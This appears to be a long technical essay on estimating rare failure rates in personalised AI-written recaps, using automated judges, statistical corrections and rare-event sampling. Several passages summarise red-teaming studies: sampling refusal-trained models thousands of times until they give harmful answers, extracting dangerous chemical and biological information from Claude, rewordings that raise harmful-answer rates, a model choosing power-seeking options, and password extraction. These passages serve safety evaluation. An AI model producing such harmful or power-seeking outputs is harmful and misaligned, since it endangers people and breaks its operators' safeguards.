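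Littlewood and Strigini stress that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, which may not match the world. An engineer could have proved that Spotify's program always chose the day with the most new artists according to the server's calendar, and some listeners would still have received a story about the wrong day. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the point that expensive analyses showing accidents to be extremely improbable are "so often wrong".

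Unlike aircraft, recaps fit an exception that Butler and Finelli allow for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. In their example, a system that gets one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A listener gets a recap once a year, and Spotify generated all of its stories in four days, so it is feasible to produce enough outputs to test. The hard part is deciding whether each one is right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, and that more of the doubt now concerns the test oracle, the person or program that decides whether each result is correct. The oracle for 165,000 stories, let alone 362 million, has to be a judge.

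## Measuring failures with an automated judge that makes mistakes

An automated judge can grade far more summaries than people can read, but it misses some failures and flags some acceptable summaries. When failures are rare, the false alarms distort the estimated failure rate more than the misses do, because almost every summary is acceptable and could be wrongly flagged.

### Building a judge and checking it against people

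A producer can build a judge as Spotify did, by having a language model answer several small questions and write its reasoning before the verdict. The questions might include whether every number in a story matches the listener's data and whether the story mocks the listener. The reasoning comes first because a language model generates text from start to finish, so reasoning written after the verdict could justify it but not change it.

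An output is a failure if it breaks any rule, so false alarms add up across the judge's questions. If each of four questions wrongly flags 0.25% of acceptable outputs, and they rarely flag the same ones, the judge wrongly flags about 1% in total. Asking the same question in several ways can help. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a collection of toxic online comments and found that a judge that combined several prompts caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than a judge with a single prompt.

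An automated judge sometimes gives a verdict that a program cannot read. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), this happened in 5.8% of 52,500 judgments, most of them from the smallest model. The same share of 165,000 outputs would be about 9,600, or 58 times the number of failures at an assumed rate of 0.1%. The producer should therefore decide in advance whether to run such cases again or send them to a person, because counting them as passes could hide every failure in the sample.

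To measure the judge's errors, people grade a random sample of the outputs it judged, using the same rules and without seeing its verdicts. The judge's sensitivity is the share of outputs people marked as failures that it also flagged, and its false-positive rate is the share of outputs people marked as acceptable that it flagged. Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these two numbers because, if one output in 1,000 is a failure, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 99.9% of the time.

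*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions. But estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy with that judge would have taken four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample of the answers.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose 0.1% of the 165,000 sampled outputs are failures, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

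| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 149 | 16 | 165 |
| Acceptable outputs | 1,648 | 163,187 | 164,835 |
| Total | 1,797 | 163,203 | 165,000 |

The judge flags about 1,800 outputs, and about 8% of those are true failures. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true rate.

A more sensitive judge would hardly help, because even if it caught all 165 failures, only 9% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 165 false alarms, and nearly half of the flags would then be right.

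### Correcting the count

The flagged rate has two parts, the failures that the judge catches and the acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the correction formula, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to correct the results of imperfect medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

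In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the producer takes the false-positive rate to be 1.1%, the estimated failure rate is −0.012%. If it takes the rate to be 0.9%, the estimate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. Using 80% instead of 90% for the sensitivity moves the estimate only to 0.11%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the general pattern, by which a small error in the false-positive rate biases the result 999 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity when the failure rate is 0.1%.

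Both rates come from a limited number of human labels, so a corrected estimate needs an interval that reflects the uncertainty in those labels as well as in the judge's larger sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how to construct one in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They simulated 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals calculated as if the judge made no mistakes almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, to estimate how often each of six models won. Their intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

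Those tests provide little evidence about rare failures, because the simulation changed the true rate in steps of five percentage points and the lowest rate above zero was 5%. Suppose people label 2,000 of the 165,000 outputs. They will find about two failures, far too few to measure the judge's sensitivity, and the judge will wrongly flag about 20 of the rest. Twenty false alarms are compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.6% to 1.5%, so the corrected estimate would have a margin of about plus or minus half a percentage point. Lee and colleagues cut off values below zero, so the interval would run from zero to roughly 0.6%. The producer would learn more from the human labels alone, because two failures in 2,000 labels give an upper bound of 0.31%.

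Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be to beat human labels alone. By their formula, at a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs would have to be right 99.9% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough even on Chatbot Arena, where failure rates are much higher, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to text questions, and only 6 of the 56 pairings saved any human labels. None did on questions that included images.

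Shen and colleagues try to stabilise the correction by estimating the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, while confining the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. On the toxic comments and on AI answers with human safety labels, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Estimating separately for outputs where the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. These gains are useful but small compared with the increase in variance in the running example, where the corrected estimate has more than twelve times the variance of an estimate from human labels alone.

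### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that never estimates the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate. The judge grades the whole sample, people grade a random part of it, and the producer subtracts the judge's average error on that part:

estimate = judge's rate on the whole sample − (judge's rate on the labelled part − people's rate on the labelled part).

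Suppose the judge flags 1.09% of the 165,000 outputs. Among the 2,000 that people also read, it flags 22 and they find two failures. The estimate is 1.09% − (1.1% − 0.1%), or 0.09%. On average the method gives the right answer however bad the judge is, provided the outputs people read are a random sample. But a single estimate can still be far off. If the judge had flagged 26 of the 2,000, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been −0.11%.

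A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts. A weight of zero uses only the human labels, and a weight of one gives the original method. In the running example the best weight is about 0.08, so the judge's verdicts have little effect on the estimate. The table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to 2,000 human labels. The margins are approximate because two expected failures are too few for the usual bell-curve formulas to be accurate.

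| Method | Variance compared with human labels alone | Approximate 95% margin around a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | ±0.14 percentage points |
| Correction formula | 12.6 times | ±0.49 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10 times | ±0.44 |
| PPI++ with the best possible weight | 0.93 times | ±0.13 |

Chen and colleagues found the same order of methods in their experiments, where failures were common. They simulated rates between 10% and 90%, and the PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the original method. They then estimated win rates from 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each pair of models, using a tenth of the votes as human labels. At 90% confidence, the PPI++ intervals were about 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The correction formula's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, covering most of the possible range.

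In practice, the producer doesn't know the best weight and has to estimate it from the same scarce labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can therefore do worse than human labels alone if the judge's verdicts correlate too weakly with the truth. Failures are also so rare that 2,000 labels have a 14% chance of containing none. PPI++ would then set the weight to zero and estimate a failure rate of zero, and the usual formula would give an interval with no width. For the same labels, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15%.

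Reusing labels makes the results look more certain than they are. Mani and colleagues found that intervals tended to be too narrow when the same labels were used to set the weight and estimate the rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) similarly warns about training a model on the data used to test it. An engineer who rewrites a judge's prompt until it agrees with 500 human labels therefore needs new labels to measure the judge's errors.

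Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled outputs to contain failures in the same proportion as the batch. If a producer collects a set that is half failures to measure sensitivity, the method would, without reweighting, estimate the batch's failure rate at 5.6%. The correction formula would still average about 0.1% with enough labels, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in the labelled set and the batch. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this difference in a simulation.

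The closest test to the running example involves card fraud instead of AI text. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, used 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. They estimated the fraud rate 1,000 times with each of several methods, using labels for 2.5% of the transactions. Prediction-powered inference and plain random sampling both produced 95% intervals that contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, slightly less often than intended. For three methods that let a model choose which transactions to label, the intervals contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so those methods seldom selected them for labeling.

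### Testing a batch against a limit

A producer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a tolerable limit. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this. It first calculates the share of summaries the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at that limit. For a limit of 0.1%, this share is 1.089%. The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in both the judge's sample and the human labels to set a threshold. The batch passes if the share the judge actually flags is below that threshold.

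In experiments on two collections of online comments and on AI answers with human safety labels, the test kept wrongful approvals at about the intended 5%. With a good judge, it approved acceptable systems more often than a test using only the human labels. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually did even better, but none of these tests matched one in which the judge's error rates were known exactly.

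Feng and colleagues' first simulation used a limit of 25%, and they warn that their approximations may not hold when failures are rare. With 2,000 human labels and a limit of 0.1%, the margin in the running example is about 0.37 percentage points, so the batch would pass only if the judge flagged less than about 0.72% of outputs. But this judge flags about 1% of outputs even when nothing is wrong, so a perfect batch would almost always fail. People would need to label more than 43,000 outputs to give a perfect batch an even chance of passing. Without the judge, the batch would pass if people labeled 3,000 outputs and found no failures.

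Under Feng and colleagues' condition, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below about 0.07% for their test to beat human labels alone. That is lower than the 0.1% failure rate, so the correction formula and the noisy-judge test are poor choices here unless the judge almost never produces false positives. At this failure rate, prediction-powered inference remains roughly valid but wastes labels, and PPI++ saves very few labels.

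### Reading the flags and a sample of the rest

People can remove the false alarms by reading them. In a two-stage design, the judge grades all 165,000 outputs, and people then review every flagged output and a random sample of the unflagged ones. The estimated number of failures is

failures confirmed among the flagged outputs + failure rate in the unflagged sample × number of unflagged outputs.

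The judge's false-positive rate no longer appears in the calculation, so an error in estimating it can't push the result below zero. The rate still determines how much people have to read.

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, when they have to find the relevant documents in a collection too large to read. Software picks out the documents that look relevant, and the lawyers read a random sample of the rest. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate. Suppose the software rejects 90,000 documents, and a sample of 1,500 of them contains 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, so the software probably missed about 900 relevant documents. If it correctly picked out 8,100, it found about 90% of all the relevant documents.

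A year-in-review batch needs a much larger sample because failures are so rare among the outputs the judge doesn't flag. In the running example, 16 of the 163,203 unflagged outputs are failures, or about one in 10,000. The table shows what finding no failures in a sample of each size would prove, and how likely that result is.

| Unflagged outputs read, all sound | Upper bound on failures missed | Lowest sensitivity still possible | Chance of this result if the judge misses 16 |
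|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,630 | 8% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 163 | 48% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 49 | 75% | 36% |
| 30,000 | 16 | 90% | 5% |

Finding no failures in a few hundred outputs that the judge passed is almost no evidence of how many it missed, because that result is likely whether it missed 16 or 160. A producer that requires 30,000 passed outputs without a failure will probably not get them, because a judge with 90% sensitivity would leave about three failures in that many.

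Reading 5,000 unflagged outputs is a reasonable compromise. People would read about 6,800 outputs in total, including the 1,797 flagged ones. The estimate would typically be off by about 0.016 percentage points, compared with 0.038 if people read 6,800 random outputs and ignored the judge. People would also find about 149 failures instead of seven, which gives engineers many more examples to study when they look for causes.

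The upper bound improves much less. If the 5,000 were all sound, a cautious upper bound on the batch's failure rate would be about 0.18%, against 0.19% for the random sample. Meeting the illustrative limit of seven in 100,000 for moderate failures would require at least 42,000 unflagged outputs, all sound, which is as many as a random sample would need without a judge. Any failures confirmed among the flagged outputs would count toward the limit, so the required number would be higher.

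A producer can improve this estimate if it has separate evidence of the judge's sensitivity. Suppose it gives the judge 300 known failures, perhaps from last year's batch, and the judge catches 270, or 90%. Dividing the 149 confirmed failures by 90% gives an estimate of 166 in the sample, and the upper bound falls to about 0.12%. This works only if the known failures are as hard to spot as the new ones. Almost any judge would catch crude insults that engineers wrote as test cases, so testing it on those would overstate its sensitivity.

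The producer can also sample some groups of unflagged summaries more heavily than others, as long as it reweights the results. Choi and colleagues found that dividing the checks poorly increases the error. They grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when the checks were divided equally among the groups and 2.46 when they were divided by group size. Within each group, the summaries to check must be chosen at random. The fraud test shows what can happen when people instead decide where to look based on what a model flags as suspicious.

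### Mistakes in the human labels

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, but people misread rules, get tired and disagree about jokes. Choi and colleagues point out that a producer that calibrates a judge against a fallible reviewer is measuring how often the judge agrees with that reviewer, which may not be how often the judge is right.

Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate more when failures are rare. Suppose reviewers catch every true failure but wrongly fail one acceptable output in 1,000. In a plain random sample, a true failure rate of 0.1% would look like 0.2%. In the two-stage design, the same reviewers would wrongly fail about two of the 1,648 false alarms, which barely changes the estimate. But they would also wrongly fail about five of the 5,000 unflagged outputs. Scaled up to all the unflagged outputs, those five mistakes add 163 false failures and double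 the estimate. A second person should therefore check every apparent failure in the unflagged sample. There will be few of them, so this adds little work.

That check cannot catch the opposite mistake, a failure that the reviewer passed. Someone who has read 2,000 harmless stories in a row may not notice the next bad one. The producer can mix known failures into the pile and count how many the reviewers find. It should also mix flagged and unflagged outputs, so that reviewers don't assume the judge is right.

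Choi and colleagues describe how a producer can adjust its reviewers' results with the same correction formula, using the reviewers' sensitivity and false-positive rate in place of the judge's. This requires a set of outputs whose correct labels are beyond reasonable doubt, usually because several people or an expert have settled them. Settling the label is easy for a wrong artist count but may be impossible for a joke about someone's reading habits. In that case, the producer can only record how often its reviewers disagreed and report the failure rate under both the stricter and the more lenient reading.

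### Harm that a reviewer cannot see

Reviewers may also agree with one another and with the judge because none of them has the necessary information. A person who compared one of Spotify's time-zone stories with the data in its prompt would have found no error. The human label would then be wrong, and the judge's measured sensitivity would be higher than its true sensitivity, because missed failures of this kind would be left out of the calculation. Some reviewers therefore need the raw listening log, at least for a small sample. Sharing it reduces listeners' privacy, since a log with exact times can reveal when someone sleeps, travels or prays.

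The failure rate leaves out harms that can't be identified even from the full log, such as a cheerful story about the day of a funeral. If another 0.1% of outputs hurt people this way, the two-stage design would still give an estimate of 0.1%, and more human labels would only make that estimate more precise.

Before release, a producer could invite some users to read their own stories and mark anything false or painful, since the person a story describes is best placed to recognise these problems. The volunteers would not be a random sample, and recently bereaved people might be less likely to take part, so the answers could not give a sound upper bound on the failure rate. They could still reveal harms that no existing rule covers.

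## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

A random sample of 165,000 outputs is too small to test the illustrative limit for serious failures, seven in 10 million. At that rate, almost nine in ten samples of this size would contain no failures, so even a perfect judge would usually find nothing. Researchers have developed two methods for estimating such low rates. Tail extrapolation measures how close the test inputs come to failing and projects how much worse a larger set would be. Importance sampling deliberately tests more inputs where failures are common, then adjusts the estimate to correct for the uneven sampling.

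### One user's risk and the average over all users

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each input has its own failure probability, the chance that a single run produces a failure. If the inputs in a batch have failure probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the expected number of failures is their sum:

expected failures = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ = *n* × average failure probability.

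Very different batches can have the same average failure probability. If each of the Archive's 1.4 billion inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the batch will contain about 1,400 failures, and regenerating a failed story will almost certainly fix it. If instead 1,400 inputs always fail and the rest never do, the total is the same, but regenerating those stories won't help, just as it wouldn't have helped with the time-zone bug.

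A test that generates one output from each of many inputs estimates the average failure rate and can't distinguish these two cases. To estimate how often one input leads to a failure, a tester has to generate many outputs from it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), using 313 harmful requests and five openly available models trained to refuse them. When each model gave only its most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the requests produced something harmful, depending on the model. When each model gave 10,000 random answers to each request, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests produced something harmful at least once. For one version of Meta's Llama model, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

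A recap producer delivers only one output per input, but a one in 10,000 chance of failure still matters if millions of inputs share it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest failure probabilities in a set of inputs tend to grow in a regular way as the set gets larger. A tester can therefore measure them in a small set and forecast them for a large one:

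1. Estimate the failure probability *p* of each test input, for example by generating from it hundreds of times.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier input.
3. Rank the inputs by score. In a test of *M* inputs, the share of all inputs at least as risky as the one ranked *i* is roughly *i* ÷ *M*. Call this share *S*.
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, to the ten highest scores. The slope *a* is negative because riskier inputs are rarer.
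5. Extend the line to the point where *S* = 1 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of inputs in the release.

Solving for the score at that point gives

*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*,

and converting it back gives the forecast failure probability, exp(−exp(−*Q*)). The double logarithm spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

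Suppose a producer tests 1,000 inputs. The riskiest has a failure probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest 0.07%, and the fitted line has *a* = −5 and *b* = −14.54. For the riskiest of 100,000 inputs, *Q* is −(11.51 − 14.54) ÷ (−5), or about −0.61, which converts to a failure probability of 16%.

| Inputs in the release | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 5.5% |
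| 100,000 | 16% |
| 1 million | 31% |

Each forecast is the level that one input in *n* exceeds on average, so it is not an upper bound. Even if the line is exactly right, the riskiest input in a release of *n* has a 63% chance of exceeding the forecast.

The same line also gives the average failure probability, if we assume that it describes every input and not just the riskiest ones. With a slope of −5, the average is *e*ᵇ × 5!, or about 5.8 in 100,000. That is just inside the illustrative limit for moderate failures and amounts to about 81,000 failures in a batch the size of the Archive. Nearly half of them would come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 inputs, which are riskier than anything the producer is likely to have tested. If the system regenerated a failed output from the same input, the new output would have about a 3% chance of failing too. This is more than 500 times the average,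 because failures come disproportionately from risky inputs.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Absolute error is misleading for rare events. If the true probability is one in 100,000 and the estimate is zero, the estimate is off by only 0.001 percentage points, yet it could lead a producer to expect no failures in a batch that will contain 14,000 failures. Researchers therefore often use the log error, which counts the factors of ten between the estimate and the true probability. An estimate that is ten times too high or too low has a log error of 1. The direction of the error also matters, because an estimate that is too low can lead a producer to release a bad batch.

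Jones and colleagues tested their method on attempts to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from four versions of Anthropic's Claude. They had 100,000 prompts for each substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, were too low 72% of the time.

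The average log error was 1.7, a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands. In many of these errors, both the forecast and the actual probability were tiny, because a failure in this test meant producing one specific sentence. Testing for a specific sentence takes little computation, since a program can calculate the probability of a given text in one pass without generating anything.

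Failures in recaps can't be found by searching for one specific sentence. The test closest to this situation is a smaller one in which Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers from each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average log error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were higher, which left less room for large misses. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would fail more than half the time.

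Another of their tests used instructions for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, which resemble a recap's prompt more than an attack does. They forecast how likely the riskiest instructions were to make the model choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the test set had made the model choose the harmful option more than half the time, which is when a forecast is most useful.

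A recap's producer can generate many stories from each input quickly. Spotify's system wrote about 4,000 stories a second, so it could have produced 500 stories for each of 1,000 inputs in about two minutes. Grading the stories is harder. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would make a safe input appear to fail 1% of the time, and the fitted line would reflect the judge's mistakes. People would have to check the flagged stories, at least for the inputs that look riskiest. An input with no confirmed failures has no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the producer also needs at least ten inputs with confirmed failures.

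### When the forecast is too high or too low

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain why these forecasts go wrong. Even if the true relationship is a straight line, a forecast based on ten points is too high on average, partly because the formula divides by the slope. If chance makes the fitted line too shallow, the forecast rises by more than it would fall if the line were too steep by the same amount.

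This error grows as the forecast extends further beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum measure it in units of the change in score for each unit of log *n*, which is 0.2 in the example above. The average overestimate is 0.79 units when the release is 10 times the size of the test, 1.53 when it is 100 times as large, and 2.26 when it is 1,000 times as large. A million simulated trials at each of these ratios closely matched the calculation. In the example, an overestimate of 1.53 units would turn a true worst case of about 8% into a forecast of 16%. The error makes forecasts more cautious, which fits the finding that only about a third of the earlier forecasts were too low.

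Forecasts can also be wrong because the data don't follow a straight line. If very risky inputs become rare faster than the line predicts, the forecast is even higher than it should be, and if they become rare more slowly, it may be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum examined this on WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, using 5,000 conversations to forecast the extremes among 50,000 for five measures, including answer length and a toxicity score. The forecasts were too high on average for four of the five. For several of these measures, this was probably because the data approached a ceiling that the straight line didn't account for.

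The dangerous case is a rare group of inputs with a much higher risk than the rest. If the group makes up a share *ε* of all inputs, the chance that a test of *M* inputs misses it entirely while a release of *n* inputs includes it is

(1 − *ε*)ᴹ × [1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ].

Suppose one listener in 10,000 has a listening history that tends to produce insults. A batch the size of the Archive would include 35,000 such listeners, but a test of 1,000 random listeners would have a 90% chance of including none. The line would then describe only the other listeners, and the forecast would contain no warning about this group. Even if the test included one or two of them, the forecast could swing widely depending on how many it happened to include.

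Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a small model that had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately good at extracting it, but a rare group was much better. In one example, the forecast chance that the riskiest of about 2,000 prompts would reveal the password was 35%, but the true chance was 93%.

This error is especially likely in a personalised batch because it contains so many unusual people. Fable's offensive summaries seem to have depended on the subjects of a few books. A random test of a few thousand readers could easily have missed some combination of subjects that the model would mock. Fitting a separate line for each group that seems risky would help only with groups that someone has thought of.

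Schwarzer and Niekum also tried training the model itself to make its failures easier to forecast. Their first version often succeeded by making the model worse, since a model that fails often is easy to predict. They then blocked any change that would make the model more likely to fail on an input. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the improvement was only about 1.4-fold over three runs, so it is too early to rely on this method for a product.

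### Testing where failures are common

Importance sampling estimates the average directly. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of the batch made up of inputs of type *x*, and let *f*(*x*) be their failure probability. The batch's average is

average = Σ *P*(*x*) × *f*(*x*), summed over all types.

Suppose the producer tests a different mix, in which type *x* has the share *Q*(*x*). (This *Q* is unrelated to the forecast score.) Multiplying and dividing each term by *Q*(*x*) changes nothing:

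average = Σ *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over the new mix, with each result multiplied by a weight, *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*). The producer can therefore draw *m* outputs from the new mix, add up the weights of the failures and divide by *m*. This estimate is correct on average as long as the new mix includes every type of input that can fail. The reweighting used earlier for listeners in one small country was a simple case of this method.

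Suppose that 0.1% of inputs contain an obscene song title and that 4% of the outputs from those inputs are failures. Among the rest, the failure rate is one in 100,000, so the overall failure rate is 5 in 100,000. The producer tests 10,000 outputs, half from each group.

| | Inputs with obscene titles | All other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the batch | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
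| Weight of each failure | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Expected failures in 5,000 outputs | 200 | 0.05 |

If the test finds 200 failures in the risky group and none elsewhere, the estimate is 200 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or 4 in 100,000. This is close to the truth, while a plain random sample of 10,000 would have contained no failures 61% of the time. But the test has a 5% chance of finding a failure among the other inputs, and that one failure, with a weight of almost 2, would raise the estimate to 24 in 100,000. The method is right on average because occasional high estimates balance more frequent low ones, but a producer usually runs the test only once.

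The ideal mix would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in the batch. Every output would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate. Nobody can construct this mix without already knowing where all the failures are. The practical methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

### The five-nines study

In engineering, "five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure failure rates approaching that level on school mathematics problems that current models almost always solve. They changed the names and numbers in nine problem templates to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Their study is the closest to a recap because a recap also inserts different data into a fixed template.

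They found the errors were concentrated in a few inputs. In one template, a question about how many blue golf balls a juggler had, 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In two other examples, with different models, a single value was involved in 81% and 86% of the errors.

To exploit this, Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. It starts by testing all values equally often, then increases how often it tests the values that turned up in failures, and repeats this for ten rounds. They kept between 10% and 50% of the original mix in the final test so that no input received an extreme weight. They then reweighted the results as above.

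In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. No other combination of model and template reduced the number of tests by more than a factor of about 17, and many reduced it by less than a factor of three. When errors were spread widely, the method needed almost as many tests as uniform sampling. The 99% confidence intervals contained the reference rate about as often as they should, but the researchers reported only the settings that passed this check.

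The savings also depended on a step that recaps lack. Each model answered every problem several times, and the researchers counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong. This removed random slips and left the errors a model makes consistently. The 156-fold saving came from a vote among 16 answers, but with four answers the same model and template showed practically no saving. A recap delivers the first story the system writes, so its failures will probably be more scattered.

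Mathematics problems also have an answer key. If a producer used an unreliable judge instead, the method might learn to concentrate on inputs that the judge grades incorrectly. The study also changed each name and number independently, but in listening data, a listener's country, language and favourite genre tend to be correlated.

The study shows why such small rates are worth measuring. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates ranged from 0.025% to 0.061%. In a batch the size of the Archive, that difference would amount to about 500,000 failures. Some combinations of model and template produced no errors in a million tests, so the researchers could give only an upper bound on the failure rate, about five in a million.

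### Finding rare outputs from one input

Other methods keep the input fixed and look for rare outputs. Angell and colleagues did this by sampling from an altered version of the model that produces failures more often. They weighted each output by the probability that the original model would write that exact text, divided by the probability that the altered version would. If the original would write a particular insult once in a million attempts and the altered version once in 100, its weight is 1/10,000.

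Suppose that 250 of 500 outputs from the altered version are failures, and that these failures have an average weight of 0.0002. The estimated failure rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 outputs from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues report that they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. On the harmful requests, their estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with counts from 10,000 samples of the original model. They left out requests that produced no harmful answers in those 10,000 samples, so the comparison provides little evidence about much rarer failures. A count of ten failures in 10,000 is also imprecise, with a 95% range of about 5 to 18.

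They then tried ordinary but leading questions that might make a model flatter the user or invent facts, which are more realistic risks for a recap. The method did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for the rarest failures.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the riskiest rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from 2 in 10,000 to 45%. That was the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical change would matter less. Still, a harmless-looking edit to a recap producer's prompt could change the rate of rare failures.

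To use this method, the producer needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A company that runs its own model has them, but one that pays to use a closed model over the internet usually doesn't. The altered version must also be able to produce every kind of failure that the original can. If it writes insults but never falsely reports a death, the estimate will leave out false reports of deaths.

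*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failures without altering the model. The method starts many outputs from the same input and pauses at several points to sort the unfinished texts into groups by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It copies some of the texts that seem likelier to fail, drops some of the common ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its original total weight.

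For example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished stories look risky and together have 1% of the total weight. The method replaces them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.01 ÷ 500 = 0.00002, and the model continues each copy separately. If 50 of the copies end in failures, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. Without the copying, the ten risky stories would have produced about one failure.

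In the main experiment, a small model wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story. A count from about a million stories put its probability at one in 80,000. Liu and colleagues averaged 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, and the three best versions of the method came within 1% to 4% of this figure. That agreement was partly luck, because individual runs varied by more than the estimate itself, and even the average of 40 could easily have been off by a quarter. The reference figure was also uncertain, since the million stories included only about 13 toxic ones. The researchers calculated that the two most efficient versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that sorted the unfinished stories only by their toxicity so far needed more samples than plain sampling.

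The method helps a producer whose rules may change, because the same samples can be reused under a new definition. When the researchers lowered the threshold for toxicity after sampling, they reused the same stories, and their estimates for the broadest definition differed from the reference by 1% to 14%. Two methods that had targeted the original definition, including Angell and colleagues', were off by 58% and 61%. The best versions still need access to the model's internal calculations, because an unfinished text may contain few visible signs of how it will end.

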